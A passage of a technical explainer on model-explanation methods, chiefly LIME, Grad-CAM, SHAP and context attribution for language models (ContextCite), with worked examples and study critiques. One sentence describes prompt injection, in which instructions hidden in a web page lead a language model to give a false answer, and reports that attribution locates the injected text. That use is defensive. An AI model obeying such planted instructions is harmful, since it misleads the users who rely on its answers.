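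A blog post that accompanies the released code gives an example of the last step. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, assigns a forum message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. In the explanation, "Host" and "NNTP", two words from the message's header that have nothing to do with religion, have weights of 0.14 and 0.12 towards atheism. Without them, the linear model predicts 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and deleting them from the message brought the forest's probability close to that.

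The first step limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". That label depends on the tone of the whole photo, so a list of superpixels can't explain it.

Most of the computing time goes into the third step. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes. This time adds up if every prediction needs an explanation. To reduce it for tabular data, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, use methods from the statistical design of experiments to choose copies that each add as much information as possible, instead of drawing them at random.

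### A worked example

Suppose a model rates how positive a film review is, on a scale from 0 to 1. One review contains the words "not" and "good", and LIME uses only these two words as features. There are four possible copies, including the original. The second column shows the model's outputs, and the last two columns show the outputs of two linear models fitted to them.

| Words kept | Original model | Linear model, equal weights | Linear model, very narrow kernel |
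|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.1 |

We first give every copy equal weight. The copies with "good" average 0.5 and those without it average 0.4, so the coefficient of "good" is +0.1. The copies with "not" average 0.2 and those without it average 0.7, so the coefficient of "not" is −0.5. The constant is 0.65. R-squared, a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model reproduces. Here it is about 0.74.

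No linear model can match all four outputs. Adding "good" raises the score by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9, in a review without "not", but lowers it by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.1, in a review with "not". A linear model has only one coefficient for "good", which, with equal weights, is the average of the two effects.

With a very narrow kernel, the copy without either word has almost no weight compared with the other three. The linear model can then fit those three exactly, with coefficients of −0.2 for "good" and −0.8 for "not" and a constant of 1.1. Each coefficient is the prediction for the original review minus the prediction with that word removed. "Good" now counts against a positive rating, although neither the review nor the model being explained has changed.

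If the squared distance is the number of missing words, the coefficient of "good" changes sign at a kernel width of about 1.2. At that width, each missing word halves a copy's weight, the coefficient is exactly zero, and LIME would report that "good" makes no difference. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that coefficients can also be zero at certain widths in the version for tables. According to the documentation of ELI5, another software library that implements LIME, changing the size of the neighbourhood can produce opposite explanations.

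R-squared doesn't help choose a kernel width here. It approaches 1 as the kernel narrows, because the only copy that the linear model gets wrong gets very little weight. For that copy, the linear model predicts a score of 1.1, which is outside the scale.

### Text, images and tables

Explanation methods can lose some of their theoretical properties when programmers turn them into software. For this reason, Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, recommend stating whether an assessment concerns the algorithm, the implementation or both. This matters for LIME, since most people use the released code with its default settings, and these differ from the 2016 paper. LIME's documentation and the code itself give the following defaults:

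| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Word | Superpixel | Column, divided into four ranges |
| How LIME switches it off | Deletes the word everywhere in the text | Fills the superpixel with its average colour | Draws a value from another range |
| Number of copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25, with distances multiplied by 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
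| Most features in an explanation | 10 | 100,000, so in effect all | 10 |

For text, LIME by default treats all occurrences of a word as one feature. If "good" appears twice in a review, LIME deletes both. Another setting treats each position as a separate feature and replaces a deleted word with a placeholder, which makes more sense for models that use word order.

In the paper, LIME greys out superpixels in images, while the code fills each with its average colour, so a patch of snow that LIME has "removed" is still white. The code also selects features last, fitting a weight for practically every superpixel and then, by default, displaying the five with the highest positive weights. As with the ReLU in Grad-CAM, the reader sees no evidence against the class.

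Tables need a different approach, because an income or an age can't be absent. The code divides each column into four ranges that each contain a quarter of the training data. To make a copy, it picks one of the four ranges at random for every column and draws a value from it. The entry in $z'$ is 1 if the value falls in the same range as the original and 0 otherwise. An explanation therefore refers to a range, for example "income between 28,000 and 41,000 raised the probability of a loan". It compares that range with a mixture of the other three, whereas for images the comparison is with a single filler.

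The kernel differs from the paper as well. The code takes the square root of the weight, which gives

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

so the same $\sigma$ describes a wider neighbourhood than in the paper. With the defaults for images, a copy that keeps half its superpixels has a weight of 0.50, and one that keeps a quarter has a weight of 0.14. For tables, the squared distance is the number of columns whose value falls in a different range. Even a copy that differs in every column still has a weight of 0.41, however many columns there are. Explanations of tables are therefore much less local by default than the method's name suggests.

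The last difference is in the fitting. The code uses ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights slightly towards zero, instead of ordinary least squares. It also selects features without Lasso. For explanations of up to six features, it adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that improves the fit most. For longer explanations, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest weights.

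Garreau and von Luxburg mathematically analysed LIME's default version for tables, without feature selection. They found that it passes two basic tests when there are enough copies. If the original model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to that model's. If the model doesn't use a column, that column's coefficient is zero, apart from random noise. For decision trees, however, they found misleading artefacts.

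### The original experiments

One explanation reveals little about a model as a whole, and people don't have time to read thousands, so SP-LIME (submodular pick) chooses a small set of predictions for them to inspect. It explains many predictions, then scores each feature's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all the explanations. It picks predictions one by one, each time taking the one whose explanation adds features with the highest total importance among those not yet covered. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. It works for text, where the same word can appear in many documents, but Ribeiro and colleagues left images for later work because superpixels in different photos aren't the same features.

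The first experiment tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. Each model could use at most ten words per review and was simple enough that the researchers could see which words it used. LIME's ten-word explanations contained over 90% of those words on average, for both model types and both sets of reviews. A method that greedily removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

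This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words in simple models. It is weaker evidence that the weights are right, because the test only checked whether a word was on the list. In the "not good" example, LIME would get a perfect score at almost any kernel width, whether the weight of "good" was positive or negative. Irrelevant words on the list didn't lower the score either.

In the second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who distrust a random quarter of the words. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those words would change it. LIME identified untrustworthy predictions better than three other methods, for every model tested. But the comparison favoured LIME over two of those methods. For LIME, the simulated user removed the distrusted words from the linear model and checked whether the linear model's prediction changed. For the greedy method and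 for randomly chosen words, the user rejected any prediction whose explanation contained even one distrusted word. With a quarter of all words distrusted, a random list of ten will contain at least one about 94% of the time.

For their experiments with people, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell forum messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One was trained on the original messages and the other on a version with many of the words that don't generalise removed. In the original training data, for instance, the header word "Posting" appeared in 22% of messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The researchers also collected 819 web pages on each topic to test the classifiers on new material.

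| Training data | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on test accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. In each version of the experiment, 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk instead saw explanations from both classifiers, with up to six words for each of six messages, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and they did best with LIME explanations selected by SP-LIME. The greedy method also helped people choose correctly, so a large part of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable list of words. It probably also helped that a word like "Posting" is obviously a bad reason for a prediction.

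Workers could also improve the worse classifier. They saw ten explanations of ten words each and marked words for deletion. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words, and new workers repeated the process on the retrained classifiers in two further rounds. After the last round, accuracy on the new web pages had risen considerably. Each worker took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took three workers just under 11 minutes in total. The workers knew nothing about machine learning and never saw the web pages.

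In the wolf experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photos, chosen so that all the wolves and none of the huskies were in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were right, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered again.

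| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large and fits what the researchers knew about the classifier, but the experiment had no control group. Twelve students had already noticed the snow the first time they saw the ten photos, and others might have noticed it just by looking at them again. The experiment also tested only one case, in which the classifier was bad and LIME explained it correctly, so it can't show how students would react to a misleading explanation of a good classifier.

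### Attributing a language model's answer to its context

Language models often answer questions using documents in the prompt, such as web pages that a search has turned up. A user may want to know which passages led to an answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this context attribution and solve it with almost the same recipe as LIME. The features are the sentences of the documents, and the output is the probability that the model generates its original answer again:

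1. Make copies of the prompt, each with a random half or so of the sentences deleted.
2. For each copy, compute the probability $p$ of the original answer, and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, but this quantity can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
3. Fit a linear model with Lasso. Each sentence's weight is its attribution score.

The same procedure works for one statement within a longer answer. In that case, $p$ is the probability of the statement given everything before it.

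Most answers depend on only a few sentences, so Lasso can find them from a small number of copies. In one example, a language model used a 98-sentence document to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica. Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 copies to fit the linear model, and found that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one, so a linear model described these effects well.

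These scores differ from the citations that many chatbots add to their answers. A citation is supposed to point to a passage that supports the answer, whereas ContextCite looks for passages that caused it. If the model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, no passage supports the answer, but ContextCite can still find the misread sentence. If the model already knew the answer from its training, all the scores should be near zero. (*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) is devoted to this case.)

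Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. In the first test, they deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the answer's probability fell. In the second, they used the scores to predict the effect of deleting random sets of sentences. With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. The first test is more independent, because the second favours ContextCite, whose linear model is fitted to predict the effect of random deletions.

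The scores can also help locate the text responsible for a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in, for example, a web page to make a language model give a false answer. When such an attack had worked, ContextCite ranked the injected text as the most influential part of the prompt more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite leaves out LIME's weighting by closeness, so all copies count equally, and a typical copy lacks half the sentences. The main alternative, leave-one-out, deletes one sentence at a time from the full prompt, which amounts to LIME with a very narrow kernel. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation to leave-one-out, but the two can disagree for the same reason that the coefficients of "good" did. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the converted probability of the answer is 4 if the prompt contains at least one of them and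 0 if it contains neither. Deleting either passage alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0, while a linear model with equal weights gives each a score of 2. The zeros may suit somebody who wants to shorten the prompt, provided they delete only one of the passages, but would mislead somebody who wants to know where the answer came from.

Leave-one-out takes a lot of compute for long prompts, because it needs one run of the model per sentence. AttriBoT reduces the compute in several ways, including running a smaller language model in place of the original. The smaller the substitute, the less its scores match the original's. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, object that surrogates such as ContextCite's come with no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when parts of the prompt interact. They instead estimate all the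 leave-one-out values from derivatives of the model's output. For a given accuracy, the number of runs doesn't grow with the length of the prompt once the prompt is long enough. This guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", meaning roughly that higher-order derivatives have less and less effect, and measurements on the small model Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this. Unlike ContextCite, the method needs access to the model's internals. It also has the same problem with duplicate passages as leave-one-out, since even a perfect estimate would give both of them a zero.

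In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) keep the surrogate but try to use fewer runs. They choose each new set of passages based on the results so far, so that most runs go to the passages that look influential. Their method matched or exceeded the quality of existing methods with up to 30% fewer runs. It also works on commercial models if the provider returns word probabilities.

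*Tokengeist* (2026) extends attribution to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps. An agent's final message may depend on an earlier message that depended on a database search result. A single round of attribution might stop at the earlier message. Tokengeist applies an attribution method repeatedly, first to the final message, then to whatever that message depended on, and so on back to the original sources. With ContextCite as the method, this improved every measure of accuracy for all four language models tested.

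A more drastic change is to drop the linear model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains an energy-based model, a network that outputs one number for how well its inputs fit together, and scores sentences by how much this number changes. Such a surrogate can represent interactions like the one between "not" and "good", but people can't read it as they would a list of coefficients. One of the paper's tests checks whether the user's question ranks above the background text, and another compares the sentence ranking with a different language model's estimate of how informative the sentences are. Explanations score well on both tests if they look sensible, so the tests measure plausibility more than faithfulness.

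## What each explanation says about the prediction

Suppose we use Grad-CAM and LIME to explain why a network labelled a photo "wolf". Grad-CAM gives the muzzle its strongest colour, and LIME gives the superpixel containing the muzzle a coefficient of 0.2. The colour and the coefficient measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong.

### Reading a colour and a coefficient

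Before rescaling, the value of a Grad-CAM cell is a weighted sum of the features the network detected at that position. It estimates how the class score would change if all those features became slightly weaker. In the earlier example with two feature maps, the muzzle cell had a value of 2, so weakening the features there by 1% would lower the wolf score by 1% of 2, or 0.02. This is exact for a network with CAM's two-step head. For other networks it is approximate, partly because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map.

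A strong colour in a Grad-CAM heatmap means that the network detected features at that position that together raise the class score. Weakening them by a small percentage would lower the score more than weakening the features at a paler position in the same photo by the same percentage. The colour doesn't show how far the score would fall if that part of the photo were removed. A position without colour may be irrelevant or may count against the class, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

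For LIME, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out the values that the coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. With a very wide kernel, the coefficient of region $j$ is

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{region } j \text{ kept}] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{region } j \text{ removed}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of the model's output over the copies. A coefficient of 0.2 means that the probability of "wolf" was on average 20 percentage points higher in copies that kept the muzzle than in copies that didn't. A typical copy also lacks about half of the other superpixels. As the kernel narrows, nearly intact copies count for more, until the coefficient is the effect of removing only the muzzle from the complete photo.

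| | Grad-CAM | LIME for images |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Effect of small changes to the features detected at a position in the actual photo | Average effect of removing a region, mostly from copies that lack other regions too |
| Output explained | Class score | Class probability |
| Sign | Positive only, in the standard version | Positive and negative, but the software displays only positive ones by default |
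| Units | None after rescaling | Change in probability |
| Resolution | One value per cell of the layer, such as 14 by 14 | One value per superpixel, often 50 to 100 |
| Access needed | Feature maps and gradients | Outputs only |
| Cost | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | Hundreds to thousands of forward passes |

Grad-CAM and LIME can disagree because Grad-CAM explains a class's score, while LIME explains its probability. Suppose "wolf" and "husky" are the only classes, with scores of 5 and 3, and thick fur adds 2 to both. Weakening the fur lowers the wolf score, so Grad-CAM colours it. Removing the fur changes the scores to 3 and 1, but the probability of "wolf" stays at 88%. If removing the fur leaves the probability unchanged in every altered copy of the image, LIME gives the fur a coefficient of zero.

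Neither method draws reliable borders. *LIMEcraft* (2021) compares them on photos of skin lesions and describes Grad-CAM's heatmaps as coarse, without sharp boundaries. LIME's boundaries are sharp, but they come from the algorithm that finds the superpixels. In one photo of a lesion with varying colours, some superpixels contained both lesion and healthy skin. LIME gives each superpixel a single coefficient, so it can't show which of the two the model used. The LIMEcraft tool lets a person correct the superpixels by hand.

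### Where the evidence is, but not what it is

Both methods show where the evidence lies. Neither shows which property of that place mattered, such as its colour, texture or shape.

Grad-CAM doesn't show which property of a region mattered, because it adds the feature maps together. One map might respond to grey fur and another to a pointed outline, but each cell of the heatmap contains only their weighted sum. LIME replaces a whole superpixel, so several properties change at once. The default filler removes the texture but keeps the average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a region that resembles its filler can get a coefficient near zero even if it is important for the prediction. A low coefficient could therefore mean that the region is irrelevant, or that the model uses only its colour.

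Grad-CAM and LIME highlight regions that influenced a prediction, but they don't show which properties of those regions mattered. *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods* (Devireddy, 2025) applied both methods to a network's predictions for seven animal photos. For a ladybug, LIME mainly highlighted the red shell with black spots, and Devireddy took this as confirmation that colour and pattern were crucial. They may have been, but LIME would have highlighted the same region if the network had recognised the shell's round outline. To test whether colour mattered, one could recolour the shell blue, keep its shape and spots, and see whether the prediction changes.

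### Redundant evidence

The two methods can also disagree when they explain the same output and use the same regions. Suppose the last convolutional layer has one feature map with two cells, one for the muzzle and one for the ears. Their values are $A_1 = A_2 = 1$, and the wolf score is

$$S = \min(1, A_1 + A_2)$$

Either region is enough for the full score of 1. Making one of them slightly stronger or weaker keeps the sum above 1, so the score doesn't change. Both gradients are zero, the feature map gets a weight of zero, and the Grad-CAM heatmap is blank. (This is the saturation problem that Score-CAM was meant to avoid.)

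LIME can explain the same score by removing regions, which sets their values to 0. The score is 1 for the intact photo and for the copies missing only the muzzle or only the ears, and 0 for the copy missing both. If all four are weighted equally, those with the muzzle average 1 and those without it average 0.5, so the muzzle's coefficient is 0.5. The ears also get 0.5, the constant is 0.25, and R-squared is 2/3. With a very narrow kernel, the copy missing both regions has almost no weight. The other three all score 1, so both coefficients are close to 0.

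The explanations are all correct, but they measure different effects. Grad-CAM's blank heatmap shows that small changes to either region don't affect the score. With the narrow kernel, LIME's zeros show that removing either region alone leaves the score unchanged. With equal weights, LIME shows that each region helps on average, because the muzzle adds 1 to the score when the ears are hidden and nothing when they are visible. But someone who sees only the blank heatmap or the zeros could easily conclude that the network ignored both regions, although removing both takes the score from 1 to 0.

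The coefficients of 0.5 can mislead too, because they would be the same if the network needed both regions:

| | Either region is enough | Both regions are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score | $\min(1, A_1 + A_2)$ | $\max(0, A_1 + A_2 - 1)$ |
| Grad-CAM | Blank | Both equally coloured |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 each, constant 0.25 | 0.5 each, constant −0.25 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 0 each | 1 each |

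With equal weights, only the constant differs, and LIME's pictures don't show it. Garreau and Mardaoui found the same coefficients in a more general setting. If a model outputs 1 only when all parts of a shape are visible, and the shape is spread over $p$ superpixels, each superpixel gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. Three indispensable regions would therefore get only 0.25 each. Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed the formula on images of handwritten digits, using 1,000 copies per explanation.

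A list with one number per region can't show whether either region is enough for the prediction or both are needed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit, that scores for individual features can't represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the wolf example, the muzzle and ears would form one group, and removing them together would show the group's full effect.

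### How often explanations disagree

To study how common such conflicts are in practice, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, they usually meant that the most important features differed, were ranked differently or had opposite signs. Nearly all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

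Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, news texts and photos. They tested LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients with respect to the input, but not Grad-CAM. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, scores a feature by its average effect when added to different combinations of the other features. For news texts, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photos, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, but 0.001 between two of the gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

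The 0.90 is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, because LIME and KernelSHAP both fit linear models to copies of the image with the same superpixels removed and so probably share many errors. The 0.001 comes from comparing rankings of single pixels, a much harder test than ranking superpixels.

To see how people deal with disagreement, Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 participants pairs of explanations for predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend. When participants saw a conflict, they said which explanation they would rely on and why. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

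Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring something like fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 people. Later papers sometimes overstate the evidence. *Position* (2026) attributes the finding that 84% of users encounter conflicts to "a large practitioner study", but it comes from the 25 interviews.

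Newer papers differ on what it means when explanation methods disagree. *XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to investigate. *Position* argues that methods have different mathematical objectives, so nobody should expect them to agree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly think that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually a mistake, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. They want researchers to report those assumptions, such as the reference value and the way a method alters the input.

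The second view seems closer to the truth for Grad-CAM and LIME. They disagree completely in the redundant-evidence example, yet examining the network would reveal no error in either. The disagreement is still useful to someone who knows what each method measures, because a blank heatmap alongside two coefficients of 0.5 strongly suggests saturation. *GRANITE* (2026) tries to reduce disagreement between methods. It attributes conflicts to how methods handle interactions and correlated features, and divides the data into regions where these have little influence, so that the methods agree within each region.

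### Grad-CAM and LIME on the same images

If explanations show where the evidence lies, they might also help flag wrong predictions. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026) tested this with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*. They trained six networks to identify malaria parasites in small crops of blood smear images and combined the networks' predictions. For each crop, they averaged the Grad-CAM heatmaps over several networks, ran LIME with 100 copies, and kept the top quarter of each map.

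Bitew and colleagues counted a method as supporting a prediction if its top quarter sufficiently overlapped the box that marked the parasite. Of the predictions supported by at least two of the three methods, 86.2% were correct, compared with 78.9% of the rest. Accuracy rose from 73.8% with no supporting method to 89.5% with all three. This is evidence that predictions are more reliable when the highlighted region is the parasite. It is weaker evidence about agreement itself, because two methods that agreed on a patch of background would not count as support.

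Other comparisons rely on looking at the pictures. In Devireddy's photos, LIME tended to cover the whole body of a dog or bird, while Grad-CAM concentrated on the face or the head and beak. For a coyote and a cat, LIME also highlighted some background. These differences don't show which method was more faithful. Small changes to the face could well affect the score most, even if removing any part of the body lowers the probability a little.

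In *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020) applied both methods to a network that lists the LEGO bricks in an image. Grad-CAM inspired more trust in the network than LIME did for 80% of respondents. Cian and colleagues also found Grad-CAM more useful for improving the network, but recommended using both methods because they gave complementary information. The 80% measures how convincing the explanations were, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

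### Formal limits on what an explanation can show

Mathematicians have also asked what anyone could learn from an explanation, however carefully they read it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some methods can be no better than guessing at showing how a model responds to a feature. The main theorem has four premises:

1. The method is complete. The attributions add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output for one or more reference inputs.
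2. The method is linear. If the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
3. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of values that the user is asking about.
4. The user knows only that the model belongs to a rich class, one that allows any behaviour near the input to be combined with simple, piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

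Suppose the user wants to know whether the model has a certain local behaviour, such as an output that rises when the feature increases. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour in a model that has it, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out in a model that doesn't, both for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity} \le 1 - \text{specificity}$$

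Flipping a coin achieves equality, with 0.5 for each.

An example with one feature, the amount of snow, shows why. The current amount is 0.5 and the reference value is 0. In model A, the score is twice the amount of snow. In model B, the score rises from 0 to 1.5 as snow increases to 0.25, then falls by 2 per unit of snow. Both models have a score of 0 without snow and 1 at the current amount, so a complete method gives snow an attribution of 1 in both. But a little more snow raises the score in model A and lowers it in model B. The gradient distinguishes them, since it is 2 for A and −2 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can always detect whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature.

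The theorem covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, but not LIME or Grad-CAM. Bilodeau and colleagues list LIME among the methods that don't satisfy the first two premises. In the "not good" example with a very narrow kernel, LIME's coefficients add up to −1.0, although the review's score is only 0.4 lower than the score without either word. They don't discuss Grad-CAM, but the redundant-evidence example shows that Grad-CAM isn't complete in general, because the blank heatmap adds up to 0 while the score is 1 with the evidence and 0 without it. With CAM's two-step head, the heatmap's cells before the ReLU do add up to the score, apart from a constant factor. But everything after the feature maps is linear in that case, so the fourth premise fails for that part of the network.

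A method the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change a feature or whether the output was sensitive to it. On the tabular data, LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. Their version of LIME added noise to individual pixels, and the tests changed one pixel at a time, so the image results provide little evidence about LIME with superpixels.

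An alternative is to choose a specific question and query the model directly to answer it. Suppose the question is whether a 5% change to the ten pixels of a watermark can change the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms. This takes many more queries than LIME, but the result comes with a guarantee.

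Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, set a lower bar. They ask whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone doesn't. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of models that the user considers possible, $f$ the actual model and $x_0$ the input. The prediction narrows the class to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, and the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$:

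$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a random sample of other inputs on which the models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can produce fewer combinations of outputs than those in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$.

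Gradients fail this test if $\mathcal{F}$ contains all differentiable functions, because changing any such function in a tiny area around $x_0$ can give it a different gradient there without changing its outputs on the sampled inputs. Gradients become informative if the user also knows that they are bounded and can't change arbitrarily fast. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth. Where either method is uninformative, collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help.

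These results depend on what the user knows. A trained network may be much smoother than the class it belongs to, but the user can't rely on this without evidence. An explanation also counts as informative if it rules out just a few possibilities in a tiny area, which is a weak guarantee. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but far from sufficient for a useful explanation, and accept that uninformative explanations can still help with tasks like debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

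The theorems are about tabular data, and none directly covers LIME or Grad-CAM. Günther and colleagues mention LIME as a variant of gradient explanations, and say that many of their negative results extend to anything that can be derived from the raw gradient. LIME with a wide kernel can't be derived from it, because two models can have the same gradients but different LIME coefficients. In the redundant-evidence example, the gradients are zero and the coefficients are 0.5, while for a model that always outputs 1, both are zero. Grad-CAM uses gradients from inside the network and combines them with the feature maps. The argument about bending a function would probably still apply to it, since one could change the part of the network after the feature maps so that its gradients differ for this photo, without changing its predictions for other photos.

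## Whether the two families are really distinct

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide post-hoc explanations into six kinds: simplification, feature attribution (which they call feature relevance), text explanations, visualisations, local explanations and explanations by example. Their survey lists LIME under simplification, SHAP under feature relevance, and Grad-CAM among the attribution methods for convolutional networks.

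The families overlap. LIME is a form of model simplification but also counts as a local explanation, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that a method can belong to several branches of a taxonomy, depending on how one looks at it. LIME could just as well be classed under feature relevance, since its coefficients are also attributions.

### Where surveys put LIME

In the same year, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM published a different scheme in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019). They arrange explanation methods in a decision tree of questions, such as whether the user wants to understand one prediction or the whole model. Surrogates appear only on the whole-model branch, while LIME and SHAP are on the single-prediction branch with methods that highlight parts of an image. Yet they define a surrogate as a second, usually readable model that approximates a more complex one,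 and LIME's linear model fits that definition near one input.

Schwalbe and Finzel classify methods separately by the access they need and the type of output they give. In their taxonomy, Grad-CAM and LIME both output feature importance but differ in access. They call LIME a corner case because its linear model may itself serve as the explanation. They also found it hard to separate helper models that fully imitate the original model from those that capture only one aspect of it, such as feature importance, so they use "surrogate" for both.

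In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues group LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM together as methods that score features for a single prediction, and put surrogates for a whole model in another group. They divide the first group into model-specific and model-agnostic methods. They class occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time and records how the output changes, as model-specific, although it needs only the model's outputs.

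### Three distinctions in one

Surveys classify LIME in different ways because the usual contrast with Grad-CAM combines three distinctions: whether the user gets scores or a simpler model, what access the method needs to the original model, and whether it probes that model with gradients or by altering the input. Grad-CAM and LIME differ in all three respects, but other methods resemble Grad-CAM in some and LIME in others.

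| Method | What the user gets | Access needed | How it probes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Scores | Feature maps and gradients | Gradients |
| Score-CAM | Scores | Feature maps and outputs | Masks parts of the photo |
| Occlusion | Scores | Outputs | Covers one region at a time |
| LIME | A linear model whose weights are scores | Outputs | Removes random sets of regions |
| KernelSHAP | A linear model whose weights are scores | Outputs | Removes random sets of regions |
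| TREPAN | A decision tree | Outputs | Collects outputs for many inputs |
| DeepRED | Rules | Outputs of each layer | Collects layer outputs for many inputs |

Occlusion is model-agnostic like LIME but doesn't fit a surrogate model. In the "not good" review, the original score is 0.1. Deleting "good" raises it to 0.3, so occlusion gives "good" a score of −0.2. Deleting "not" raises it to 0.9, so "not" gets −0.8. LIME with a very narrow kernel gave the same two numbers, so the user sees the same explanation even though LIME fits a linear model and occlusion only does two subtractions.

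KernelSHAP is even closer to LIME. SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among the players who earned it. KernelSHAP computes them with the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, but with different weights. If there are $M$ features and a copy keeps $k$ of them, its weight is proportional to

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

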